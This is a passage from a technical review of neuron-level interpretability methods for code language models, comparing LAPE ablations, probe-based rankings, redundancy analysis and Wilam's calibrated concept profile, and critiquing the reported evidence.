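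LAPE did well on this test for natural languages. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models, then set the selected neurons to zero. In most cases, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. They also asked GPT-4 to rate answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers in Chinese averaged 4.30 normally, 4.18 with random neurons zeroed and 2.46 with Chinese neurons zeroed.

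Chinese and Japanese were harder to separate. About 25% of their neurons overlapped, and removing either language's neurons also made the model worse at the other. Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share characters. Programming languages share keywords, operators and a lot of English, so we would expect more overlap between their neurons.

### Removing 400 neurons per language

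Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 50,000 GitHub files in each of 11 languages (including HTML, a markup language) and up to 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. The default thresholds selected a different number of neurons for each language, which made the languages hard to compare. Kargaran and colleagues therefore selected the average number for every language, about 400, or roughly 0.1% of the model's neurons. They then set each group of 400 to zero and measured the change in perplexity in the 11 languages and English.

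This table shows the rises that Kargaran and colleagues report for the language whose neurons they removed. For Llama 3.1, it also shows the largest rise in any other language.

| Neurons removed | Llama 3.1: same language | Llama 3.1: largest rise elsewhere | CodeLlama: same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.43 | C++, 0.20 | 0.01 |
| C++ | 0.23 | C, 0.32 | 0.01 |
| C# | 0.17 | Go, 0.11 | 0.00 |
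| Java | 0.07 | JavaScript, 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Rust | 0.35 | Go, 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Python | 0.40 | Ruby, 0.21 | 0.07 |
| JavaScript | 0.46 | PHP, 0.08 | 0.15 |
| PHP | 0.64 | Python, 0.26 | 0.06 |
| HTML | 0.10 | JavaScript, 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Go | 1.00 | Rust, 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Ruby | 0.46 | Python, 0.27 | 0.04 |
| English | 0.58 | JavaScript, 0.13 | 0.19 |

In Llama 3.1, ten of the twelve groups of neurons had their largest effect on their own language. The C++ neurons mattered more for C than for C++, and the Java neurons more for JavaScript than for Java. Several groups also had effects on other languages that are hard to reconcile with Kargaran and colleagues' description of them as negligible. For instance, removing the Rust neurons raised perplexity by 0.27 for Go and 0.35 for Rust.

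Kargaran and colleagues also removed larger groups of up to about 15,000 neurons. For most languages in Llama 3.1, the gap between the target language and the average of the others widened as the groups grew, but it widened less for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. They conclude that LAPE can't isolate effective neurons for C# and Java. They connect this with a separate experiment, in which they took 581 code snippets that exist in seven languages and compared the model's internal vectors for each snippet across those languages. In Llama 3.1, the vectors for C# and Java matched those for the other languages best. If the model represents Java much as it represents related languages, few neurons will be active for Java alone.

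Removing any group of neurons hardly changed Java's perplexity, and none of the other eleven groups raised it by more than 0.05. The paper reports the increases without the starting values, so part of this result may simply reflect a low starting perplexity for Java.

One way around this problem is to compare how much each group of 400 neurons affects a single language. In Llama 3.1, perplexity for every language rose most without that language's own neurons. C# perplexity rose by 0.17 without the C# neurons and by at most 0.04 without any other group. For Java the figures were 0.07 and 0.05, which are too close to mean much without a random control, which Kargaran and colleagues don't report. So I think the failure is convincing for Java and doubtful for C#, at least with groups of this size.

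In CodeLlama, by contrast, the largest rise was 0.19, for English, and removing the C# and Java groups had no effect on their own languages to two decimal places. As the groups grew, English was the only language with a clear margin over the others. Beyond 12,500 neurons, or 3.5% of the model, removing a group sometimes harmed other languages more than its target.

Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's training explains the difference. Its developers trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, most of them code, which may have led the programming languages to share neurons. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and comparing two models isn't enough to confirm or reject it.

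In both 32-layer models, most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons that LAPE assigned to exactly one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, just before the output, and Llama 3.1 had more of these than CodeLlama. This location is plausible because the last layers determine the output tokens, and programming languages differ more in their tokens than in the algorithms they express. CodeLlama's smaller number of exclusive neurons would also help explain why removing a group of its neurons had so little effect on the target language in particular.

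### Testing whether the programs still work

Yin and colleagues ran a preliminary test of LAPE on one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, with five programming languages. LAPE selected between 1,260 and 2,752 neurons for each language. The researchers set these neurons to zero, had the model write solutions to the HumanEval-X problems and recorded pass@3. The table shows the change relative to the intact model's score.

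| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% | −5.8% | +4.6% | −2.6% | +6.1% |
| Java | −5.4% | +4.3% | +3.1% | −2.6% | +21.2% |
| Python | −17.9% | −20.3% | −7.7% | −15.4% | −36.4% |
| Go | −14.3% | −8.7% | +1.5% | −2.6% | +18.2% |
| JavaScript | −7.1% | −10.1% | −10.7% | −10.3% | +15.2% |

Removing the "Python" neurons lowered the Python score less than any other, and the model solved more Java problems without its "Java" neurons. If the labels were right, removing a language's neurons would have lowered that language's score the most. Yin and colleagues conclude that LAPE doesn't reliably find language-specific neurons in code models, and they then developed the PLS score, which also uses the loss gradient.

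The relative percentages make some of these changes look bigger than they are. Python's score fell from 46.34% to 42.77%, or about six problems out of 164. A score in that range has a standard error of about four percentage points, so this drop could easily be due to chance. JavaScript's score fell from 40.85% to 26.00%, or about 24 problems, which is less likely to be due to chance.

But that fall may have nothing to do with Python. Yin and colleagues didn't compare the LAPE neurons with random groups of the same size, though later in the paper they removed random groups of other sizes. Removing 2,290 random neurons lowered JavaScript Pass@3 by 38.8%, slightly more than removing the 2,752 "Python" neurons did. Removing 4,656 random neurons lowered it by only 8.9%, and removing 315 raised Java Pass@3 by 8.6%. Pass@3 evidently varies a lot with which neurons are in the group, and one random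 draw per size isn't enough to measure that variation. The safest reading of the table is that no LAPE group harmed its own language more than a random group might have.

Two details make the test even less decisive. Scores on this benchmark should be multiples of 1/164, but most of the scores after removal are not, so it is uncertain how many problems they are based on. About two thirds of the units that Yin and colleagues count can't be gate branches. If they applied LAPE to all the units they counted, they used its zero threshold on values that Tang and colleagues didn't design it for.

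### Why activity counts suit code poorly

Most of what a model needs for writing Java is also useful for writing C# or C++. A neuron that responds to `for` loops in every language has a high entropy, so LAPE excludes it from all the language groups. Yin and colleagues call this a misclassification, but I think the exclusion is accurate because such a neuron is neutral between languages. However, it means that LAPE's list of Java neurons leaves out the shared neurons the model uses for Java, which may be the ones that matter most. In their test, removing 14,304 neurons that LAPE had classed as language-agnostic reduced the score to zero in all five languages.

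Variable names, operators and comments look alike across languages. Yin and colleagues point out that this token overlap can bias a neuron's entropy even when the neuron is unrelated to loops or any other construct.

LAPE depends on how often a neuron is active, but not on the size of its gate value. Suppose a neuron is active equally often in Python and Go, but its gate is at 0.1 on most Python tokens and at 5 on most Go tokens. LAPE doesn't reflect this difference. It also doesn't reflect a distinct gate level in one language if the neuron's gate is below zero in every language.

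*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) makes a histogram of each Llama-3.1-8B neuron's gate values in each of seven natural languages, then measures how much each pair of the neuron's histograms overlaps. It selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of them, overlaps little with all the rest. This method found 1,983 single-language neurons that LAPE had missed. Replacing their activations with the average from the other languages raised the loss on the target language by 0.295 nats and on the others by 0.004 nats. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE had selected, the increases were 0.103 and 0.021 nats.

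Tang and colleagues tried a version of LAPE that used a neuron's mean activation in each language instead of how often it was active. Removing the neurons this version selected did more harm to unrelated languages than removing those selected by frequency. For example, removing Indonesian neurons affected Spanish.

A neuron's activation depends on its up branch as well as its gate. Gerstner and Schütze point out that an open gate doesn't determine the activation's sign, so a neuron could be active on 60% of Java tokens and 60% of Python tokens but push the prediction in opposite directions. If the up branch is close to zero, a neuron counted as active contributes almost nothing.

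Counting positive products instead of positive gates makes LAPE worse. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that gates were positive about 25% of the time, with large differences between languages, whereas products were positive about half the time in every language. With products, nearly all neurons therefore have close to the maximum entropy, so the ranking carries little information. The paper measures selectivity as the rise in loss on the target languages divided by the rise on the others. Selecting neurons by their products lowered LAPE's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5, even though the intervention was still applied at the gate. The same change lowered the histogram method's selectivity from 273.7 to 193.9. The paper tests only natural languages, so it is unknown whether the histogram method would do as well on programming languages.

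Kargaran and colleagues warn that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. Neuron A's probability of 0.55 for C# would exceed the threshold for CodeLlama but fall just below the one for Llama 3.1. Researchers also choose different cut-offs. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, five times as many as the default, while Kargaran and colleagues replaced the default with groups of equal size.

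LAPE compares languages, so a neuron's score depends on which ones a study includes. Leaving C# out of the worked example lowers neuron A's entropy from 0.84 to 0.27, which makes a neuron shared by Java and C# look specific to Java. Yin and colleagues studied five languages without C#, while Kargaran and colleagues included it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons selected for English may depend on which languages it is compared with. When English was compared with six other natural languages, LAPE assigned it 61 neurons, and disabling them did not measurably harm the model's performance on English text. Kargaran and colleagues compared English with 11 programming languages and selected 400 neurons for it, and disabling those raised perplexity on English by 0.58. The second group is also larger, so the choice of comparison languages may not fully explain the different results.

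### Perplexity and passing tests

Kargaran and colleagues found a language-specific effect in Llama 3.1 for most languages, while Yin and colleagues found none in the same model. Their different outcome measures could explain much of this disagreement. A rise of 0.40 in Python's perplexity might come from slightly worse guesses at variable names, which would not stop a program from working and so would not change pass@3. With at most 164 problems per language, a small real effect on working programs could also be impossible to distinguish from noise.

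Yin and colleagues also removed three to seven times as many neurons per language, compared fewer languages when choosing them, and possibly drew them from other parts of the model. A direct comparison, which neither study made, would remove one group of neurons and measure both perplexity and pass@3, then do the same for several random groups of the same size.

On current evidence, LAPE can find neurons in Llama 3.1 that matter more for predicting tokens in one programming language than in others. The effect is strong for Go and PHP but almost absent for Java, and in CodeLlama it is weak for every language. There is no good evidence that these neurons are necessary for either model to write working programs in the corresponding language. A "Python neuron" identified by LAPE is one whose gate is open unusually often on Python files, and any stronger claim about it requires a separate test.

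## Ranking neurons with a trained classifier

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the code from the model's activations, while the model stays fixed. The probe gives each neuron a weight, and researchers can rank the neurons by the size of these weights. Unlike a count of how often a neuron is active, a probe can use the size of the neuron's activation and information that several neurons carry together.

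### From weights to a ranking

Suppose the property is a token's type, such as keyword, identifier or number. Researchers run labelled code through the model and record each neuron's activation a_i at every token. The usual probe is logistic regression, with one weight θ for every pair of neuron i and type t:

- the score for a type: s_t = Σ_i θ_(i,t) a_i + b_t
- its probability: p_t = e^(s_t) / Σ_u e^(s_u), summing over all types u
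- the training loss: −ln p_correct + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The last two terms, called an elastic net, penalise large weights. The λ₁ term also pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons towards zero.

Linguistic correlation analysis ranks the neurons for one type by the absolute value of their weights. Researchers can then keep neurons from the top of the ranking until their absolute weights add up to a chosen share of the total. For example, if three neurons have weights of 1.5, −0.2 and 0.8 for "keyword", the absolute values add up to 2.5. The neurons with weights 1.5 and 0.8 make up 92% of that, so a 90% cut-off keeps those two.

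A large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. The neuron with weight 0.8 ranks below the neuron with weight 1.5, but it changes the score more if its activations are typically ten times as large. Putting all activations on a common scale first avoids this problem.

Correlated neurons are harder to rank. If two neurons always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the score. A probe with a total weight of 3 on the pair predicts equally well whether the weights are 3 and 0, 2 and 1, or 1.5 and 1.5. The λ₁ penalty is the same for all three splits, while the λ₂ penalty is smallest for the even one. At 1.5 each, both neurons rank below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 2, even though their shared signal has a larger effect on the score. When two neurons are very similar but not identical, chance variation in the training data can determine which one gets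 the larger weight.

### Redundancy analysis

Redundancy analysis removes such duplicates and tests how few neurons a probe needs:

1. Compute the correlation r between the activations of every pair of neurons, and use 1 − |r| as the distance between them.
2. Merge the closest neurons or clusters repeatedly, until no two clusters have an average distance below a threshold.
3. Keep one random neuron from each cluster and retrain the probe on these.
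4. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on all the neurons.

Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of −0.9, so their distance is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3 they form a cluster, since either can replace the other in a probe if the sign of its weight is flipped. Neuron C has a correlation of 0.8 with A and −0.5 with B. Its distances are 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.35, so C stays separate.

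The analysis would then keep either A or B at random, so a report that lists A as important could just as well have listed B.

### Seven models and four tasks

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to code in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, adapting methods from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They describe their work as the first neuron-level analysis of source code models, but *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* had already tested single neurons in autoencoders on Java programs. The claim is therefore safer if limited to pretrained language models.

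They studied CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXCoder and two versions of CodeGPT, one trained on Java and one on Python. They also included BERT and RoBERTa, which they list among their "code-trained" models although their table gives English as the only training data. They define a neuron as one of the 768 numbers in the vector that each layer outputs, rather than as an MLP unit. The embedding layer and 12 transformer layers together have 9,984 neurons per model.

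There were four tasks:

- labelling Java tokens with one of six types
- deciding whether a C function contains a defect
- deciding whether two pieces of code are clones
- deciding whether a description in English matches a piece of code (code search)

For the last three, they fine-tuned each model on the task, then probed the vector of a single token that summarises the whole input.

In their full procedure, they chose the smallest set of lower layers that matched the full probe's accuracy, clustered the units in those layers, and ranked the remaining units by probe weight. The table shows the range across the seven models.

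| Task | Score with all 9,984 units | Units removed by ranking alone | Units removed by full procedure | Largest loss after full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tagging | 74.6–88.6% | 95.9–99.7% | 94.0–99.5% | 0.3 points |
| Defect detection | 48.4–66.8% | 95.1–99.9% | 96.0–99.9% | 1.2 points |
| Clone detection (F1) | 0.72–0.83 | 95.3–99.9% | 97.0–99.9% | 0.009 |
| Code search | 46.5–54.1% | 85.0–95.7% | 95.0–96.0% | 0.3 points |

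Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95% of the neurons are redundant for these tasks. The table roughly supports this, with a few exceptions. Ranking alone removed only 85% of the neurons in both CodeGPT models for code search, and the full procedure removed 94% in two models for token tagging.

The code search result means little, however, because the probes scored close to chance even with all the neurons. They were right between 46.5% and 54.1% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so removing neurons couldn't lower their scores much. RoBERTa has the same problem in defect detection, where its score rose from 48.4% to 57.0% after ranking had removed all but nine neurons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the removed neurons might have added noise, or that the smaller probe might rely on spurious features. A badly fitted full probe would also explain the increase.

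In clone detection, a probe using only nine units came within 0.03 of the full probe's F1-score for four models. This result is stronger but less surprising, because fine-tuning had already trained those models to put the answer in the vector that the probe reads.

Token tagging used the models without fine-tuning, so it reveals more about what they learned in pretraining. But the task seems to need little knowledge of code. RoBERTa scored 85.9%, higher than UniXCoder and both CodeGPT models. For GraphCodeBERT, a probe on the embedding layer alone scored 88.5%, compared with 88.4% for a probe on all layers. The embedding layer does not combine a token with its neighbours, so the probe could assign most types from the tokens themselves.

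The clustering results are less clear because the text and the table give different figures. According to the text, clustering removed no units from UniXCoder in token tagging and more than 70% from every other model. The table shows that it removed 56% from UniXCoder and none from GraphCodeBERT, RoBERTa or CodeGPT-Java.

Sharma and colleagues also used the ranking to select individual units and looked at the words that activated them most. The clearest case was unit 519 in layer 5 of CodeGPT-Python, whose top five words were all numbers. Unit 47 in CodeBERT's embedding layer activated positively on numbers and negatively on identifiers. They interpret it as a polysemantic neuron, but it could equally have the single function of separating numbers from identifiers.

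### Changes between versions

The paper first appeared in May 2023 as *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses*. That version covered four models and three tasks, without clone detection, and its token tagging used Python with four token types. The February 2024 version has the new title, covers seven models and four tasks, and uses Java for token tagging. Both versions give the figure of over 95%.

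Two of the researchers later wrote theses on the subject. *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models* (Sharma, 2024) reports that over 95% of neurons can be removed without significant loss of accuracy on three software engineering tasks and one high-performance computing task. *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task* (Hu, 2024) reports the same figure for the seven models on token tagging. Both theses come from the same project, so they are not independent replications.

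### Neurons that are enough for a probe

In these experiments, "removing" a neuron means that the probe no longer receives its activation. The model still runs with all its neurons, and the removed ones still help compute the values of the 9 or 499 that remain. A probe might predict a token's type from one neuron in layer 12, but that neuron may depend on thousands of others in earlier layers.

The results therefore support only a limited form of compression. If a probe works well on the lowest two layers, a classifier for that task could run only those layers. The results don't show that anyone could delete 95% of a code model's neurons.

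The rankings also do not identify which neurons are necessary for the probe. Sharma and colleagues found many different subsets of neurons that matched the full probe, which suggests that the same information is available in many places. Their results tables include no random subsets of the same size, so it is unclear how much better the ranking is than choosing a few hundred neurons at random.

### Probes that memorise the labels

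A probe can also score well by memorising each word's label. This is especially easy in code, where an equals sign or a bracket always has the same type. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every distinct word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. For example, every `len` might become a "number" and every `return` a "string". Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

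On the unfiltered tokens, Sharma and colleagues' probe for CodeBERT had an accuracy of 0.99 on the real labels and 0.77 on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 0.22. They then removed tokens whose type never varies. On the filtered Java data, accuracy was 0.86 on the real labels and 0.15 on the random ones, which raised selectivity to 0.71.

The filtering itself causes part of this increase. In the first version of the paper, they also removed every word that occurred in both the training and the test data. Memorised labels then don't help on the test data, so control accuracy should fall to chance however well the probe can memorise. Chance for six types is about 0.17, close to the 0.15 they report. The filtering does make the real accuracy more convincing, since the probe can't have memorised the test words. But the probe could still use spelling, because digits identify a number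 and quotation marks usually identify a string.

Some of the printed figures also need checking. The two versions give identical results for the unfiltered data, although one describes Python and the other Java. The first version also lists a selectivity of 0.64 for GraphCodeBERT on filtered data, but the accuracies it lists, 0.89 and 0.35, differ by 0.54.

Researchers still use selectivity and have adapted control tasks to check for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position instead of by word, to test whether a probe only detects where in a sequence an activation comes from. A similar control would suit code, where imports usually come at the top of a file.

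However, the control accuracy of 0.77 depends on what CodeBERT retains about each token as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a control accuracy of 74.5% for a method that its other tests had rated as highly selective. It questions the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. If the activations identify the word, they make its random label easy to look up.

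### Good classifiers with bad rankings

Researchers often judge a ranking by giving a probe only the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They compared three rankings:

- Linear sorts neurons by the weights of a linear probe.
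- Gaussian uses a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations, and repeatedly adds the neuron that improves its performance most.
- Probeless needs no classifier. It averages each neuron's activation for every label and adds up the absolute differences between the averages.

For instance, if a neuron averages 2.0 on keywords, 0.5 on identifiers and 0.4 on numbers, its Probeless score is 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 3.2.

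They tested both the linear and the Gaussian classifier with each ranking, its reverse and a random ranking. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, which has 768 units per layer. In almost half of them, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, as expected. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear one did with its own top neurons, and sometimes it was the other way round. The linear classifier also did better on small sets of neurons with the Gaussian classifier's ranking than with its own.

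Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked units to test whether the model used them. They shifted each unit from its average for one label towards its average for another, aiming to change only the attribute, such as the gender of a Spanish word. With 50 units from the Probeless ranking in layer 2, 37% of predictions became the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero had almost no effect.

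Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings in the probe tests, but it usually did best in this one. For Spanish singular and plural in layer 12, it reached 40% with 80 units, compared with 23% for Linear with 150 and 16% for Gaussian with 140. The test favours Probeless somewhat, because it shifts each unit in proportion to a difference between averages, and Probeless selects the units where these differences are largest. Even so, doing well with a probe didn't guarantee a large effect on the model.

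Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a good classifier can perform well even with a bad ranking. In the second version of their paper, they say they compared their ranking with Probeless, but the results tables don't include the comparison.

### Accuracy that is always close to 100%

Wilam tested whether probe accuracy could track how OpenCoder-1.5B learns Python constructs during training. For each construct, a linear probe was trained to separate prompts in which a token is part of the construct, such as the `for` of a loop, from prompts in which the same token appears elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. The test prompts came from code patterns absent from the probe's training data. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50.

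| Probe on the residual stream, 164 constructs | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| After 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| After 83.9 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| After 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Accuracy was near its maximum at the earliest trained checkpoint. At every trained checkpoint tested, 145 to 148 of the 164 constructs reached at least 0.99, and the lowest accuracy was 0.902. A researcher therefore can't use accuracy to tell which constructs the model represents better or how its representation changes over the next two trillion training tokens. The task may be too easy, since a quotation mark or comment sign earlier in the line can reveal the answer. But a harder comparison, between the `for` of a loop and the `for` of a comprehension, still had a median accuracy of 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint on.

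The probe also beat chance on the untrained model, whose weights are random, with an accuracy of 0.653. A probe on the MLP neurons for 31 constructs reached 0.802. Random layers still pass on some information about the surrounding tokens, and a trained classifier can use it. Accuracy above 50% is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a construct unless it is compared with the accuracy on an untrained model.

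The margin, which measures how far a test prompt lies from the probe's decision boundary, rose for 128 constructs until 83.9 billion tokens of training and then fell for 149. But it is a single number per construct and doesn't identify any neurons, which is one reason Wilam uses the calibrated concept profile instead.

### Correlating activations with another measure

Researchers can also rank neurons by correlation, without training a probe. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, did this with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model:

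1. Train a soft prompt, which is a set of 20 vectors placed after the input, to make the model better at a task. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. Choose a number to compute for every example, such as the model's loss or whether the example needs a certain skill. They call this the auxiliary metric.
3. Record each MLP neuron's activation at the soft prompt's positions, and correlate it with the metric across examples.
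4. Rank the neurons by the size of the correlation, and read the examples with the highest and lowest activations.

Reading activations at the soft prompt gives a fixed set of positions for inputs of any length, so there is no need to choose how to combine activations over a whole program or paragraph. Correlation also doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, unlike probe weights or Probeless scores. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the metric marked examples with overlapping words, the cut-off for the ten most correlated neurons was 0.43. For a yes-or-no metric that splits the examples evenly, a correlation of 0.43 means that the neuron's average activations for the two groups are 0.86 standard deviations apart.

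The method can find patterns that nobody has labelled. On multiple-choice arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues used the loss as the metric and looked at the ten questions with the lowest activations for one selected neuron. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to pick the right answer. The neuron's activations also differed clearly between questions with and without this shortcut.

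The printed formula could miss neurons with strong negative correlations, because it takes each neuron's largest correlation over the 20 positions before ranking neurons by absolute value. A neuron with correlations of −0.8 at one position and 0.1 at another would get a score of 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues did not test code tasks. For code, the metric could be whether a generated program passes its tests, but easy problems would probably have both higher pass rates and distinctive activations. A neuron could then correlate with success just because it responds to short or familiar problems. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave to future work whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour.

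## Comparing activation on a construct with activation on ordinary code

To find the neurons that respond to `for` loops, a researcher could average each neuron's activation over code with loops and subtract its average over code without them. Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking uses differences of this kind. Suppose a neuron averages 1.4 on code with loops and 0.4 on other code. The difference of 1.0 does not by itself show that the neuron responds to loops.

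But the two groups of code may differ in other ways. If the loops come from longer or more deeply nested programs, a neuron that responds to indentation will show the same difference. Code with loops also always contains `for`, while other code mostly doesn't, so the comparison can't distinguish a neuron that responds to the token from one that responds to the loop. And some neurons' activations vary more than others', so a difference of 1.0 is large for a neuron whose activation usually varies by 0.5 and negligible for one that varies by 10.

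Wilam's calibrated concept profile (2026) tries to address all these problems for Python constructs. It controls both the code the model reads and the calculation that follows.

### Templates, corpus samples and declared distributions

With a template, a researcher fixes everything except the feature of interest. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a benchmark of English grammar called BLiMP, which has 1,000 generated sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. The researchers compared each unit's absolute activations on the two kinds of sentence with Welch's t-statistic:

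t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean for each kind of sentence, s is the spread and n is the number of sentences. With 500 sentences of each kind, a difference of 1.0 gives a t of about 32 for a unit with a spread of 0.5, and about 1.6 for one with a spread of 10. The statistic therefore corrects for differences in scale between units.

For each phenomenon, they kept the 1% of units (values in the residual stream, not MLP neurons) with the largest t. The units selected on one half of the sentence pairs overlapped with those from the other half by 63–95%, averaged over seven models. With shuffled labels, the overlap was about 1%, the chance level. Both halves came from the same templates, so this test can't show whether differently built sentences would select the same units. A separate comparison with other benchmarks found significant overlap, but covered only two areas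 of grammar.

Corpus samples have the opposite problem, because real text varies in every respect at once. Tang and colleagues and Kargaran and colleagues used such text for LAPE. A larger sample makes the selection more stable. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looked for neurons that match between two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and found that the set of matching neurons became steadily more stable as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100 million tokens. However, more text doesn't remove an imbalance that runs through the whole corpus. If loops are usually more deeply nested than other code, they still will be in a sample ten times as large.

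Wilam's alternative is a declared distribution, where a program generates the prompts from a written list of factors, such as names, nesting and nearby constructs, and logs every choice.

| | Template | Corpus sample | Declared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and literals | fixed | uncontrolled | drawn at the rates of a reference corpus |
| Nesting, length and nearby constructs | fixed or absent | uncontrolled | varied and logged |
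| Same token in another role | rarely included | uncontrolled | a separate set of prompts |
| A neuron's ordinary behaviour | not measured | not separated | measured on a separate set |
| Repeating the draw | gives the same prompts | gives another sample | gives an estimate of the noise |

### Two earlier studies with a fixed threshold

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) had already compared tokens in and out of their roles, but with a simpler rule for when a neuron counts as active. It studied a small eight-layer Python model that OpenAI released in 2025 and designed so that most MLP outputs are zero. The units were the 2,048 numbers that each MLP block outputs, and a unit counted as active if its absolute value exceeded a threshold of 0.001, 0.1 or 0.5.

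For each construct, Wilam kept the units that stayed active across many different prompts. Wilam then used "checker prompts", which contain the same token outside its role, as in `x = 42 # break`. Units that were active on the construct but not on the checker prompts counted as specific to the construct.

In layer 5, at the highest threshold, 10 of the 16 units (62.5%) for six single-line statements combined, including `import` and `break`, were specific in this sense. None of the 36 units for the 34 builtins were. These percentages are based on very few units.

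The result for builtins also follows partly from the method, which kept only units that responded to a builtin in every surrounding construct. Wilam acknowledges that this removes any response to the builtin's role in a particular context. The study describes the prompts as covering all 43 × 63 (2,709) combinations of grammar element and builtin, but gives the number of prompts as 1,276.

The threshold became a bigger problem in ordinary models, whose activations are rarely zero. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) applied the same method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using Python and Rust prompts. At a threshold of 0.001, nearly every unit was active, and at 0.1, almost none was specific to a construct. Wilam used 0.5, where differences between constructs appeared. Another rule required a unit to be active on at least 80% of the prompts, but it excluded nothing because every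 unit above the threshold was active on every prompt.

A fixed threshold can also create differences between layers and models. The share of construct-specific units peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, which Wilam interprets as a difference in where the models process constructs. But more units pass a fixed threshold where activations are larger, and nearly all units passed it in Qwen's late layers. Differences in activation size could therefore explain some of the gap between the two models' peaks.

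### Calculating the profile

The calibrated concept profile has no activity threshold. It uses three sets of prompts:

- Set A has the construct in its role, such as `for` at the start of a loop.
- Set B has the same token outside that role, in a string, a comment, a docstring or part of a name. If the token has another grammatical role, as `for` does in a comprehension, set B includes that too.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

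The calculation for each MLP neuron has four steps:

1. Record its activation x at the construct's first token in every prompt of A and B.
2. Measure its mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ on set C, at the same kind of position.
3. Standardise each activation: z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀.
4. Subtract the mean z on set B from the mean z on set A.

Take two neurons that both average 1.4 on A and 0.4 on B, and suppose that both average 0.2 on ordinary code.

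| | σ₀ on set C | Mean z on A | Mean z on B | Raw difference | Profile entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

For neuron 1, the gap between the two uses of the token is twice the neuron's usual variation. Neuron 2 hardly responds. A neuron that responded only to the token, regardless of its use, would have the same average on A and B, so its entry would be zero.

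The value of μ₀ does not affect the result, because it cancels in the subtraction. The subtraction compares the two uses of the token, in units set by ordinary code.

A neuron may behave differently on keywords than on variable names, or at the start of a prompt than at the end. Wilam therefore measures μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token classes (keywords, identifiers, symbols, and newlines or indents) and five equal parts of the prompt.

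The construct's carrier set is the 5% of neurons (7,373) with the largest entries. Every construct's set is this size, however many neurons respond to it. With 169 constructs, the average neuron belongs to more than eight carrier sets, so a neuron can be a carrier of `for` without being specific to it.

The choice of position also limits what the profile can measure. The model's attention uses information only from earlier positions, so a neuron's activation at `for` can't depend on what the loop runs over or what its body does. Sets A and B differ there only in the text before the token, such as a new line instead of a comment sign. The carriers of `for` are therefore neurons that respond to `for` where a statement can begin. They may also respond to the rest of the loop, but Wilam hasn't tested another position.

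### Generating the prompts

Wilam's inventory has 206 constructs. The generator couldn't build seven of them because of how they share a token with another entry, and eleven use recent Python syntax that is too rare in the reference corpus. Of the remaining 188, 169 passed the tokenization check. These include all 143 builtin names but only 26 elements of grammar, so a median over the 169 mostly describes builtins.

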